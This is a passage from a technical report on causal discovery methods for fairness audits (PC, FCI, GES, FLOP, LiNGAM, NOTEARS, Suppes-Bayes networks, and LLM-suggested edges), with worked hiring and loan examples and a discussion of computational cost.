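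To test how useful these rules are, they generated data from eight known graphs and tried to recover the graphs with three methods. PC deletes edges using conditional independence tests, hill climbing adds and removes edges as long as a measure of fit improves, and LiNGAM uses the shape of the noise distribution to find the direction of each edge. The table gives the edges each method returned, as a percentage of the number of edges in the true graph.

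| Method | Correct edges, without rules | Correct edges, with rules | Wrong edges, without rules | Wrong edges, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 54% | 55% | 33% | 22% |
| Hill climbing | 58% | 73% | 38% | 19% |
| LiNGAM | 52% | 69% | 98% | 68% |

PC gained least, partly because Cohausz and colleagues applied the rules only after it had directed some edges. All these gains depend on the rules being true. In this experiment they were guaranteed to be true, because the protected attributes had no parents and Y had no children.

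In real data, the rule about X fails for any attribute that can change during a person's life. For example, an injury at work can cause a disability. If X is disability, the rule forces the edge to run from disability to occupation, and so treats occupation as a mediator when it is a confounder. The rule can also cause errors when selection links race and age. If an analyst puts race alone in the first tier and age in the second, the algorithm can only direct the edge from race to age. It is safer to put both in the first tier and treat age as a confounder.

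The rule that Y has no effects fails when the data include anything that happened after the decision. Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, built a test graph in which income has no effects, but they acknowledge that real income affects health, wealth and opportunity. An auditor can often make the rule true by dropping every column that postdates the decision, which doesn't change the arrows among the earlier variables. When decisions are repeated, an earlier one can affect a later one. If last year's refusal damaged an applicant's credit record, last year's decision and this year's should be separate variables.

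A correct rule about time order can hide evidence that a variable is missing. In an example from Cohausz and colleagues, one professor discriminates by gender when grading a first course, while a later course, Y, is graded fairly. Motivation affects both results, but nobody recorded it. Gender and Y are then unrelated overall but related among students with the same result in the first course. Without the rule, the graph that fits is gender → first course ← Y. Its second arrow runs backwards in time, which shows that something is missing. With the rule, an algorithm can fit the data only by adding an arrow from gender to Y, which makes the fair professor appear to discriminate.

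### Using other prior knowledge in the search

Analysts often also know facts about particular pairs of variables. In *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery*, Schubert, Aslanidis and colleagues (2026) consider three kinds of fact: that two variables share an edge, that the edge points a certain way, and that there is no edge, which they call a gap.

If the analyst already knows that an edge exists, the search can skip every test that would have tried to remove it. Known edge directions and known missing edges also reduce the number of tests on other pairs. If two variables share no edge, conditioning on the parents of one of them makes the pair independent, so the search doesn't need to condition on variables that the analyst knows are not parents. Trying every subset of eight candidates can take 256 tests, and ruling out four candidates reduces that to 16.

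PC should still test a pair of variables that the analyst already knows share no edge, because it uses the variables that separate the pair to direct the edges nearby. Several software libraries skip this test. Suppose the truth is race → prior offences → risk score, and the analyst correctly tells the software that race and the score share no edge. Schubert and colleagues ran a chain of this shape through two libraries, pcalg and causal-learn. Both treated the outer variables as independent with nothing held fixed, and both returned a collider. In the example, the result would be race → prior offences ← risk score, which makes the score a cause of earlier offences and gives race no effect on the score. Another library, tetrad, makes the opposite error and fails to direct the edges of a real collider.

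The corrected version still searches for the separating variables, but only after it has removed other edges and fewer candidates remain. Local methods, which learn only the edges around a chosen variable, need a further correction. They look at a small set of variables, and prior knowledge may exclude the only one in that set that separates the chosen variable from a variable it shares no edge with. The method then puts a false edge between those two variables.

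In simulations with 1,000 variables, using prior knowledge during the search generally took fewer tests and less time than applying the same knowledge afterwards. On a realistic network of 107 variables, PC took too long to be practical without prior knowledge but could run with some. Accuracy hardly changed, and when the tests made no errors, most methods gave the same effect estimates either way. Fairness datasets with a dozen columns would gain little speed, so the library errors matter more for them.

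Schubert and colleagues also tested prior knowledge that was partly false. They made 10% of the known edges and directions wrong, and 5% of the known absences of an edge. Effect estimates generally got worse as they supplied more of this knowledge, because the number of wrong arrows also grew. Their methods also assume no hidden common causes and no selection, so they do not protect against the arrest problem.

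### Asking a language model for edges

A language model can suggest edges from the names of the variables. Zanna and Sano tested this on an artificial version of the Adult data with 15 variables and 28 edges, including direct edges from sex and race to income. They added random errors and a hidden cause of education, capital gains and working hours. Their program ranks pairs of variables by statistical association, by the model's confidence and by how often it has already queried the model about them. It then queries the model on whether one variable causes the other, and adds the edge unless this would create a cycle.

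| Method | Edges returned | Share of these that are correct | Share of true edges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanna and Sano's program | 17 | 79% | 46% |
| Asking the model about every pair | 69 | 33% | 81% |
| GES, which searches for the best-fitting graph | 44 | 37% | 58% |
| PC | 33 | 35% | 42% |

Only Zanna and Sano's program found both direct arrows without adding a false one from age to income. However, they tuned its settings in 200 trials per dataset to best match the true graph, which a real auditor would not have. The graph was new, so the language model is unlikely to have memorised it, but they based its arrows on earlier fairness research that the model may well have been trained on. A model that only repeated common assumptions about sex, race and income would do well on this test. In an earlier paper, *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic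 Scoring* (2025), Zanna and Sano applied the method to the real Adult data, which has no verified graph.

A graph can also be mostly right and still give the wrong answer about fairness. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the names and descriptions of 11 variables related to Alzheimer's disease. They compared three ways of asking for the graph, with five runs of each: pair by pair, one variable at a time, and a new method that requests three complete graphs, merges the best two and edits the result. The average F1, a score that combines the two shares in the table above and equals 1 for a perfect graph, was 0.69 for the new method, 0.65 for going variable by variable and 0.59 for going pair by pair.

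They then used each graph to estimate the effect of sex on a cognitive test score. In the reference graph, this effect is negative and runs only through brain volume. Twelve of the 15 runs led to the wrong verdict, including all five runs of the new method. In four of those five, sex had no outgoing arrows, so the estimated effect was exactly zero. In three of those four, the editing step had deleted the arrows after an instruction to remove weakly justified edges. Asking about one pair of variables at a time instead added a false direct arrow from sex to the score in four of five runs. The model was a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, so these failure rates are weak evidence about current models. Whatever the model, a graph that omits the arrow from sex to brain volume loses the whole effect, although that arrow is only one of 19 edges.

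Nagesh and colleagues also used two older benchmark graphs, Asia and Child, which models may have memorised. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested for this by giving a model only a benchmark's name and list of variables and asking for the edges. F1 was 1.00 for Asia, 0.44 for Child and 0.00 for the Alzheimer's graph. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) found almost perfect recall of Asia, but little or none for the other networks it checked. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) therefore treats results on public benchmarks as secondary evidence. The Alzheimer's result is more informative, although newer models may have seen that graph too. Srivastava and colleagues recommend taking new test graphs from research published after a model's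 training cutoff.

Evidence on combining a model's suggestions with data is mixed. On the Alzheimer's graph, Srivastava and colleagues raised F1 from 0.54 to 0.67 by using the model's graph as a starting point for PC. Nagesh and colleagues added a measure of how well the graph fit 100 records, and F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.56 in a single run. In Zanna and Sano's experiment, 21% of the edges from their program were wrong, compared with 67% of the edges found by asking about every pair. Schubert and colleagues tried error rates of up to 30%, and most methods' effect estimates generally got worse as the rate rose. It is therefore safer to treat a model's suggestions as edges to test than as facts that let the software skip tests.

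### Can race or sex be a single variable?

So far, this report has treated race and sex as single columns whose values could change while everything else stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to this in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*. A causal graph assumes modularity, which means that one mechanism can change without changing the others. At Berkeley, for instance, someone could in principle make every applicant write "male" on the form, and separately make everyone apply to mathematics.

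Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the causal graph treats sex as a bodily trait that causes social facts outside itself. In their view, many of those supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status, perhaps including expectations about which subjects women study. If those expectations are part of sex, comparing men and women within a department removes part of the category whose effect the analyst wants to measure. They would replace the graph with a diagram of what makes up the group, and then debate which ways of acting on the group's social meaning are wrong.

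No statistical test can settle this dispute, because sex and department are associated under both views. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the direct effect of sex may have no clear meaning, even if an algorithm learns the rest of the graph accurately.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reports one reply, that researchers can intervene on one aspect of race, such as how other people perceive it. For example, they can send employers applications that are identical except for the name. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most interpretations of such studies repeat the same mistake. But an auditor may only need to know whether a lender's belief about an applicant's race changed the decision, and that question has a definite answer.

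This reply changes the graph. Perceived race has causes, including a person's name, appearance and perhaps postal code, which breaks the rule that X has no causes. The effect is also narrower, because in the loan example the lender's belief cannot change where applicants live or what they earn. If the lender always perceives race correctly, the total effect of perceived race is the direct effect of 0.10, without the 0.22 that ran through postal code and income.

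An analyst can instead split race into components, such as ancestry, skin colour and neighbourhood, and give each its own arrows in the graph. Few datasets record them all, and someone still has to decide which components belong to race. If neighbourhood does, a lender that uses postal codes is using race directly; otherwise the lender is using a mediator, and the auditor has to ask whether that use is justified.

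## Learning the whole graph

After choosing the columns and their time order, the analyst can run an algorithm on the records to search for the arrows between variables. Global discovery learns the graph over all the measured variables at once.

A small hiring example shows what such methods can recover. An employer records each applicant's sex (S, the protected attribute X), the department they applied to (D), a test score (Q), their home region (R) and whether the employer hired them (Y). The true arrows are S → D, D → Y, R → Q and Q → Y. Sex therefore affects hiring only through department, and region affects it only through the test score.

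### PC: deleting edges by testing

PC takes its name from the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. According to *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016), they designed it to find the skeleton more efficiently than an older algorithm, SGS, which tests each pair of variables with every possible subset of the others held fixed. Since the parents of one variable are enough to separate a pair with no edge, PC only holds fixed variables that are still neighbours of the pair. Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, set out the procedure:

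1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Delete the edge between any two variables that are independent with nothing held fixed. Repeat with one neighbour held fixed, then two, and so on, until no variable has enough neighbours left. For each deleted edge, note the set that separated the pair.
3. Find every trio A – B – C in which A and C share no edge. If B is not in the set that separated A from C, make it a collider: A → B ← C.
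4. Direct as many of the remaining edges as possible with Meek's rules.

With perfect information about independences, the deletions in the hiring example are:

| Variables held fixed | Independent pairs | Edges left |
|---|---|---|
| None | S and Q, S and R, D and Q, D and R | S – D, S – Y, D – Y, Q – Y, R – Q, R – Y |
| One | S and Y given D, R and Y given Q | S – D, D – Y, Q – Y, R – Q |

No variable now has more than two neighbours, so PC stops deleting edges. The skeleton is S – D – Y – Q – R, with no edge between sex and hiring. D and Q are not colliders, because D separated S from Y and Q separated R from Y. D and Q were independent with nothing held fixed, so Y is not in their separating set, and PC directs the edges as D → Y ← Q.

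Meek's rules then work out which other directions follow:

- If A → B – C, and A and C share no edge, then B → C. The opposite arrow would make B a new unshielded collider.
- If A → B → C and A – C, then A → C. The opposite arrow would create a cycle.
- If A – B → E, A – C → E and A – E, and B and C share no edge, then A → E. With the opposite arrow, avoiding a cycle would require both B → A and C → A, which would make A a new unshielded collider.

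Christopher Meek proved in 1995 that these rules find every direction the independences determine. A fourth rule is needed only when the analyst has added arrows from prior knowledge. If the employer also recorded who received a staff badge, which depends only on being hired (Y), the first rule would direct the edge between Y and the badge toward the badge.

None of the rules applies to the original five columns, so S – D and R – Q stay undirected. Each edge can point either way, which leaves four possible graphs. In all four, department and test score are the only parents of Y. But as in the earlier comparison of a chain and a fork, the total effect of sex equals the whole hiring gap if the arrow is S → D and zero if it is D → S. Time order rules out D → S. The direction of R – Q remains unknown, but it does not change the effect of sex.

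PC assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness, no hidden common causes and no selection bias, and it outputs a CPDAG. It suits an auditor who believes the records include every important common cause and who may have to defend the graph in detail, because they can trace each missing edge to a specific test.

That test can be wrong, and with few records it tends to miss discrimination. PC treats a failure to find an association as independence and deletes the edge. Suppose the employer prefers men by the same margin in every department and at every score, and there are 1,000 applicants, two departments and two score levels. About half the applicants are women, and about half of all applicants are successful. A standard test at the 1% level has only an even chance of detecting a direct gap of roughly 10 percentage points. If it misses the gap, PC removes sex from the parents of Y.

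More records help, but faithfulness alone cannot guarantee a given accuracy at any fixed sample size. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) cites a 2003 proof of this. The usual remedy is to assume that no real association is weaker than some threshold, which for an auditor means assuming that any discrimination is large enough to detect.

*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) treats the type of test as the main design choice in PC and its relatives, because it determines both which edges are removed and which way the remaining ones point. A common option for numerical data is partial correlation, the correlation left between two variables after subtracting what the others predict. Kugler and colleagues show that outside Gaussian (bell-curve) data, zero partial correlation does not imply conditional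 independence, and conditional independence does not imply zero partial correlation. If an employer's scoring system gave men and women the same average score but spread the women's scores more widely, sex and score would have zero correlation, and PC would delete a real arrow.

PC's output can also depend on the order of the columns. Mistakenly deleting an edge changes which variables are neighbours, and therefore which sets PC tries next. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes, measured in only 63 organisms, with the columns in 25 random orders. Each skeleton had about 5,000 edges, of which about 1,500 appeared in every order and about 2,000 in no more than half of the orders. Their corrected version updates the lists of neighbours only after each round of tests, which makes the skeleton independent of column order. They found that the problem was minor with few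 variables. An auditor with a dozen columns can check for it by shuffling the columns and rerunning PC.

### FCI: allowing for hidden causes

FCI (fast causal inference) does not assume that every common cause was measured, and it also allows for selection bias. It starts with PC's edge deletions and then runs further tests, because with hidden causes, the variables that separate a pair may not be neighbours of either one. It then puts a circle, meaning "unknown", at both ends of every remaining edge. It uses colliders and a longer set of direction rules than PC's to replace some circles with arrowheads or tails. An arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end, and a tail means that it does.

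The result is a partial ancestral graph (PAG). Leaving selection aside, its edges mean:

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, directly or through other variables |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other, and they share a hidden cause |
| A ∘→ B | B does not cause A; A causes B, they share a hidden cause, or both |
| A ∘–∘ B | Either may cause the other, they may share a hidden cause, or both may be true |

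On the hiring data, FCI returns S ∘–∘ D ∘→ Y ←∘ Q ∘–∘ R, which is less specific than PC's graph. Department might cause hiring, or the two might only share a hidden cause, such as an applicant's ambition.

Knowing from outside the data that department does not cause sex removes much of the doubt, because the edge between them must then have an arrowhead at D. If a hidden variable affected both D and Y, D would be a collider between sex and that variable, and holding D fixed would make sex and hiring dependent. But the tests found them independent given D. FCI can therefore infer that department causes hiring and that no hidden cause links the two.

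An FCI edge from X to Y does not prove direct discrimination. In the earlier Berkeley example with unrecorded mathematical preparation, sex and admission are associated both overall and within departments, even if sex affects admission only through department. No recorded variable separates them, so FCI joins them with an edge although sex is not a parent of admission. PC would also keep the edge, but in its graph the edge would mean a direct effect.

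FCI still assumes faithfulness. It is the safer choice whenever the auditor cannot claim to have recorded every common cause, as is usual with social data, but it may leave the main question unanswered.

### GES and its successors: scoring whole graphs

Score-based methods treat discovery as a search for the graph that best fits the records without too many arrows. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion:

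BIC = log-likelihood − (k/2) ln n,

where n is the number of records and k is the number of quantities the graph requires the analyst to estimate. (Some papers multiply this by −2 and look for the lowest value.) The score is a sum with one part for each variable and its parents, so changing one edge means recalculating only a small part of it.

Greedy equivalence search (GES) starts with no edges. At each step it adds the edge that raises the score most, until no addition helps, and then it removes edges in the same way. Binkytė and colleagues explain that each step moves between equivalence classes, since every graph in a class has the same BIC. GES outputs a CPDAG, and on the hiring data, with enough records, it is the same one that PC returns.

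GES makes the same assumptions as PC and also needs a statistical model for the likelihood, such as linear equations or a table of rates. It suits an auditor who wants to compare whole graphs by how well they fit the data instead of relying on a sequence of tests, where an error in one can cause errors in later ones.

The penalty can make GES miss small effects. In the hiring example with two departments and two score levels, adding S → Y raises the number of hiring rates to estimate from four to eight. With 1,000 applicants, the penalty for the four extra rates is 4 × ½ × ln 1,000, or about 13.8 points of log-likelihood. The direct gap between men and women has to be roughly 16 percentage points for GES to have an even chance of including the arrow, compared with 10 for the test at the 1% level. With 10,000 applicants, these gaps fall to about 6 and 3 points. If GES returns a graph with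 no arrow from sex to hiring, the direct gap may therefore simply be too small to detect with that many records.

GES finds the right class if the records are unlimited and match its assumptions. With limited records, it can get stuck at a graph that adding or removing any single edge would not improve, even though a better graph exists. GES is now mainly a point of comparison for newer methods, which search more widely. BOSS and FLOP search over orderings of the variables. They move one variable at a time to every other position, choose each variable's parents from the variables before it, and keep the ordering with the best score. FLOP then shuffles its best ordering slightly and searches again.

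*Embracing Discrete Search* (Wienöbst, Henckel and Weichwald, 2025) compared the methods on simulated linear data with Gaussian noise. The table shows how often each method returned exactly the right CPDAG from 1,000 records. DAGMA is a recent method based on continuous optimisation, and Alarm is a standard test network from medical monitoring.

| Method | Random graphs, 50 variables | Alarm, 37 variables |
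|---|---|---|
| FLOP, 100 restarts | 60% | 82% |
| BOSS | 40% | 6% |
| GES | 0% | 16% |
| PC | 0% | 0% |
| DAGMA | 0% | 0% |

FLOP's developers ran this comparison on data that match its assumptions. FLOP did worse on graphs with a few highly connected variables, recovering 10% of them exactly. In 94% of those runs, it found a graph that scored at least as well as the true one, so a longer search would not have helped.

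Fairness datasets usually have few enough variables that greedy search is unnecessary. Exact algorithms, which have been available for decades, can find the best-scoring graph for up to about 30 variables. FLOP's score is also designed for linear relations between numerical variables, while most fairness data are largely categorical. For a dozen such columns, an exact search with a score for categorical data is probably the better option.

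Bayesian methods give a probability distribution over graphs instead of a single best graph. *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses one such method, DiBS, to study what happens when developers try to make a model fairer. The variables in its graph are accuracy, fairness metrics and the settings of the fairness methods, so the arrows describe how the software behaves, not how an employer treats applicants.

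### LiNGAM: directions from non-Gaussian noise

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can direct edges that PC and GES must leave undirected. It assumes that every variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent, non-Gaussian noise, and that there are no hidden common causes. It returns a single directed graph with a weight on each edge.

Suppose that training T raises a work score W, with W = T + N, and that T and the noise N are each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Predicting W from T leaves the error N, which is independent of T. In the other direction, the best linear prediction of T from W is W/2, which leaves the error (T − N)/2. When W is close to 2, T and N must both be close to 1, so this error is close to zero, but when W is 0, it can be anything from −1 to 1. The size of the error depends on W, so W → T cannot be right. If T and N were Gaussian, the error would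 be independent of the predictor in both directions, and the data could not show which direction is right.

The original LiNGAM relied on an iterative search that could stop at a wrong answer. *DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011) replaced it with a procedure that takes a fixed number of steps. It predicts every other variable from each candidate in turn and picks the candidate most independent of the errors. That variable comes first in the causal order. *Redefining the Shortest Path Problem Formulation of the Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model* (2024) describes how the algorithm then subtracts that variable's influence from the others and repeats the process, taking as many steps as there are variables. Finally, DirectLiNGAM predicts each variable from all the earlier ones and drops arrows with small weights.

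In Binkytė and colleagues' test with 100,000 records and Gaussian noise, PC, FCI and GES directed four of the seven edges correctly and left the other three undirected. LiNGAM directed every edge but returned the wrong graph. With uniform noise instead, LiNGAM recovered every edge and its direction.

LiNGAM's failure matters more to an auditor than its success, because it gave a complete set of arrows with no sign that anything was wrong. PC leaves an edge undirected when its direction can't be determined from the data. Even LiNGAM's successful run depended on the cut-off for small weights. Dropping weights below 0.05 gave the right graph, but a cut-off of 0.03 added a false arrow. This was one simple graph with far more records than most audits have, and the uniform noise met LiNGAM's assumptions exactly.

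In practice, noise can also be nearly Gaussian. Kugler and colleagues found that DirectLiNGAM got steadily worse as the noise became closer to Gaussian, and they know of no theory for how many records a given departure from Gaussian noise requires. They also compared DirectLiNGAM with FLOP on non-Gaussian data. On random graphs with 50 variables, FLOP was better at recovering the full set of arrows, although it only aims to find the equivalence class, because such graphs leave few edges ambiguous. On chains without colliders, FLOP found the right edges but had to guess their directions, and DirectLiNGAM did better. The hiring graph is closer to the chains, since half its edges are ambiguous.

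However, LiNGAM does not suit the hiring data, because sex, department and hiring are categorical. Binkytė and colleagues could not use it on the COMPAS or Adult data for the same reason. An auditor can best use it to direct edges among numerical variables, such as income, debt and hours worked, after checking that the prediction errors are clearly non-Gaussian.

### NOTEARS: continuous optimisation and the problem of units

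NOTEARS, which Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018) introduced in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, turns the search into a smooth numerical problem. Let V be the table of n records with d columns, and let W be a matrix with a weight for every possible arrow. NOTEARS looks for the W that minimises

(1/2n) ‖V − VW‖² + λ‖W‖₁, subject to trace(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0.

The first term is the squared error from predicting each variable from its parents, and the second penalises large weights. W∘W is the matrix of squared weights. The trace adds up all the routes from a variable back to itself, so the constraint holds only when the graph has no cycles. Standard software can then adjust all the weights together, and NOTEARS deletes those below a threshold to produce a single weighted graph. The method assumes linear effects and no hidden common causes, and the theory behind its score works best when all the noise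 terms have about the same variance.

Squared error depends on units, so the choice of units can decide the direction of an arrow. With two variables A and B whose correlation is r, the total error is Var(A) + (1 − r²)Var(B) for A → B, and Var(B) + (1 − r²)Var(A) for B → A. The difference is r²(Var(A) − Var(B)), so the variable with the smaller variance always becomes the cause. Suppose work experience has a standard deviation of 5 years and a test score has one of 10 points. The method then draws experience → score. If the employer records experience in months, its standard deviation is 60 months and the arrow reverses.

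In *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, Kaiser and Sipos (2021) found the same thing with four variables. NOTEARS came close to the true graph on the original data, but one arrow reversed after they gave every variable the same variance. LiNGAM found the right graph both times.

NOTEARS had done well in tests because simulated data suit it. In these simulations, each variable combines the effects of its causes with its own noise, so variance tends to grow from cause to effect. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found that in typical test data more than 94% of directed paths ran from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. Their deliberately crude method sorts the variables by variance and then predicts each one from those before it. It matched NOTEARS on the raw data, and both did far worse once every variable had the same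 variance. In real measurements of proteins in cells, only 57% of paths ran from lower to higher variance, close to the 50% expected by chance.

This problem is worse in fairness data, where a yes-or-no variable such as Y can have a variance of at most 0.25, while income in thousands of dollars may have one in the hundreds. Without a time order, NOTEARS will therefore tend to draw an arrow from the loan decision to income. It will also tend to draw one from sex to income, which may be correct, but it does so only because of the units. *Tearing Apart NOTEARS* (Seng, Zečević and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone can control the resulting graph by rescaling the variables, even if they can rescale only some of them. A lender's choice of units may therefore determine which arrows an auditor finds.

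In *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023) dispute part of this explanation. They give a three-variable example in which variance increases along every arrow and NOTEARS still returns the wrong graph. They argue that rescaling hurts mainly because it makes the noise variances very unequal, which breaks the assumption behind the score. But their results do not make continuous optimisation look more reliable. On 50 variables and a million records, a related method that allows unequal noise variances produced graphs about 120 edge changes from the truth, compared with 50 for an empty graph and fewer than 2 for PC.

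*Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (2024) repairs the score by using a likelihood with a different penalty, and proves that for Gaussian models rescaling no longer changes the best-scoring graph. The search can still miss that graph. When Wienöbst and colleagues put FLOP's graph into the formula that DAGMA tries to minimise, it scored better than DAGMA's own graph. There is little reason to choose the original NOTEARS for an audit today, and an auditor who receives a graph made with it should ask for the analysis to be repeated in different units.

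### Suppes-Bayes networks: a method built for discrimination data

*Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues, 2015) presents a method designed specifically for records of past decisions. Each point in its graph is one value of a variable, so "sex = female" and "sex = male" are separate points. An arrow can run from u to v only if u comes no later than v in a time order that the analyst supplies, and u raises the probability of v, so that P(v | u) > P(v | not u). The philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed these two conditions for causes. A BIC search then removes arrows that add little to the fit. Each remaining arrow has the weight P(v | u) − P(v | not u).

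To score discrimination against a group, the method takes many random walks that start at the group's point, choosing each arrow with probability proportional to its weight. The score is the share of walks that reach the unfavourable decision before the favourable one. Another measure takes the share of these walks that pass through a legitimate reason, such as low income, and treats it as explained.

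These scores can be misleading, as the loan example from earlier shows. Being Black raises the probability of refusal by 0.32, so the arrow from "Black" to "refused" gets a weight of 0.32, although the direct effect is only 0.10. "Black" also has arrows to "postal code not favoured" and "low income", and both of these lead only to refusal. Every walk therefore ends in refusal, and the discrimination score is 1, the maximum. It would still be 1 if all the gaps were a tenth as large, as long as there were enough records to keep the arrows in the graph. Such scores can show the direction of a gap but not its size, although Bonchi and colleagues present their nearly all-or-nothing scores as a strength. If the two groups are equally large, the walks also overstate the role of income, since about half of them pass through low income but paths through income account for only 0.12 of the 0.32 gap,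 or 38%.

The method can also miss discrimination. If an employer prefers men in every department but women mostly apply to departments that hire nearly everyone, being a woman may not raise the overall probability of rejection. The arrow from "female" to "rejected" then fails the probability condition before the search begins.

Bonchi and colleagues prove that the method finds the correct graph with unlimited records, but only if the time order is complete and correct and each effect occurs only when all its causes are present. Loan refusals don't meet the last condition, since a lender may refuse someone for low income alone. In such cases, if the causes of an effect are independent of one another, the method still finds the arrows from those that raise its probability. The method is useful for a first look at categorical data because it shows which particular groups, such as young applicants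 or part-time workers, have paths to a bad outcome. The auditor should then measure any suspected effect with a formula for direct, indirect or path-specific effects.

### What analysts use now

Researchers have not agreed on a rule for choosing among these methods, as Kugler and colleagues complained in November 2026. Newer searches such as BOSS and FLOP outperform GES on simulated numerical data, but fairness researchers often still use the older algorithms. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, from January 2026, used PC, GES and a method called SIMY, and found that their performance varied considerably between datasets.

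Other researchers train a neural network in advance to produce graphs for new datasets. *DAG-FM* (2026) is one such model, intended for data in which different variables follow different kinds of causal mechanism. AI agents can also guide an analyst, as in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026), where they help prepare the data and recommend an algorithm, but only a conventional algorithm may produce the graph. The software records the agent's suggestions separately from the user's choices and the algorithm's settings, so another auditor can see who or what was responsible for each step.

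For data like the hiring records, which have a few mostly categorical columns, PC or an exact score-based search is a reasonable choice if the auditor can defend the assumption of no hidden common causes. Otherwise, FCI is reasonable. Either way, the search should use the time order, because only the time order can direct the edge between sex and department here.

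## What learning the whole graph costs

To learn a whole graph, an algorithm has to search a huge number of candidate graphs, run many tests or score calculations, and have enough records to make each result reliable. These demands grow at different rates, and a shortcut that reduces one can increase another. Loranchet and Assaad (2025), in *Local Markov Equivalence for PC-Style Local Causal Discovery*, give heavy computation, the need for large samples and untestable assumptions as reasons to learn only part of the graph.

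### Counting the possible graphs

Three variables form three pairs, and each pair can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Two of them are cycles, which leaves 25 causal graphs. The number then grows very quickly:

| Variables | Possible causal graphs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 543 |
| 5 | 29,281 |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 20 | about 2.3 × 10⁷² |

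Searching over equivalence classes instead of individual graphs shrinks the search space only a little. The 25 graphs on three variables form 11 classes, and the 29,281 graphs on five variables form 8,782.

Exact score-based algorithms find the best graph without checking every one. They use the fact that every graph without cycles has at least one variable with no children. Working from smaller groups of variables to larger ones, they try each member of a group as the childless variable, choose its best parents from the other members, and reuse the best graph already found for those others. They must solve one problem per group, which means about a million problems for 20 variables and a billion for 30. This explains the limit of about 30 variables mentioned earlier.

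### Why the best graph is hard to find

The search is hard even with unlimited data. In *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard*, Chickering, Heckerman and Meek (2004) considered an algorithm that knows the exact joint distribution of some categorical variables. It must decide whether any causal graph over those variables can reproduce the distribution with at most a given number of parameters, meaning probabilities to estimate. They proved that this problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for it, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, would also give polynomial-time methods for the travelling salesman problem and many others for which nobody knows one.

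The result covers BIC and any other score that, with enough data, prefers the simplest graph that fits exactly. The problem stays NP-hard even if the algorithm can get an instant, correct answer to any conditional independence question. It also stays NP-hard when each variable is limited to k parents, for any k of three or more.

Chickering and colleagues' hardness proof depends on hidden variables. It starts from the known hard problem of removing as few arrows as possible from a graph to leave it without cycles. The proof turns each arrow into a block of recorded variables, two of which share a hidden cause. No graph over the recorded variables alone can match all the independences in a block, so a learned graph must use one of two imperfect arrangements. One needs 16 parameters for the two affected variables but lets a directed path run through the block, while the other breaks the path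 but needs 18. The simplest graph without cycles uses the 18-parameter arrangement as rarely as possible, and the blocks where it does so correspond to the arrows to remove in the original problem.

*Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard* (Claassen, Mooij and Heskes, 2013) seems to contradict the finding that learning causal graphs is NP-hard. It modifies FCI to need at most on the order of N^(2(d+2)) independence tests, where N is the number of variables and d is the largest number of edges at any one variable. For a fixed d, this bound is polynomial in N, even with hidden common causes and selection bias.

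Both results are correct because the two tasks allow different answers. Chickering and colleagues require a graph that contains only arrows between recorded variables, while FCI can also draw A ↔ B for a hidden common cause. With that edge, each block in the proof needs only 12 parameters for the two variables. The algorithm no longer has to choose between 16 and 18 parameters, so its answer can't be used to solve the original problem.

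Chickering and colleagues also describe an easy case, in which the independences in the data exactly match some graph over the recorded variables and the analyst knows a limit on the number of parents. An algorithm can then find the graph with polynomially many tests, but they thought these conditions were unlikely to hold in most real settings. Social data often have hidden common causes, so an auditor who searches for the best-scoring graph probably faces the hard case. An exact search over a dozen columns will still finish, but its arrows may reflect causes that nobody recorded.

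A polynomial limit can still be very large. For N = 20 variables with at most d = 3 neighbours each, N^(2(d+2)) is 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion. Standard FCI has no polynomial limit, because it may have to try every subset of a group of variables whose size does not depend on d. Claassen and colleagues note that this subset search often takes by far the most computation of any stage of FCI, although it usually removes very few edges.

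### How many tests PC needs

PC needs on the order of N^(d+2) tests in the worst case, because there are about N² ways to choose a pair and about N^d sets to hold fixed. An exact count for a small case gives a lower figure. Twenty variables form 190 pairs. If no variable has more than three neighbours in the true graph, PC never needs to hold more than three variables fixed. From the other 18 variables it can choose

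1 + 18 + 153 + 816 = 988

sets of size zero to three. PC therefore runs at most 190 × 988 = 187,720 tests, compared with 3.2 million from the formula. It usually runs far fewer, since it stops testing a pair once it deletes the edge.

One highly connected variable raises this limit sharply. If a single variable has ten neighbours, PC may have to hold up to ten variables fixed when it tests a pair. Each pair then has 199,140 possible sets of variables to hold fixed, which raises the limit to 37.8 million tests.

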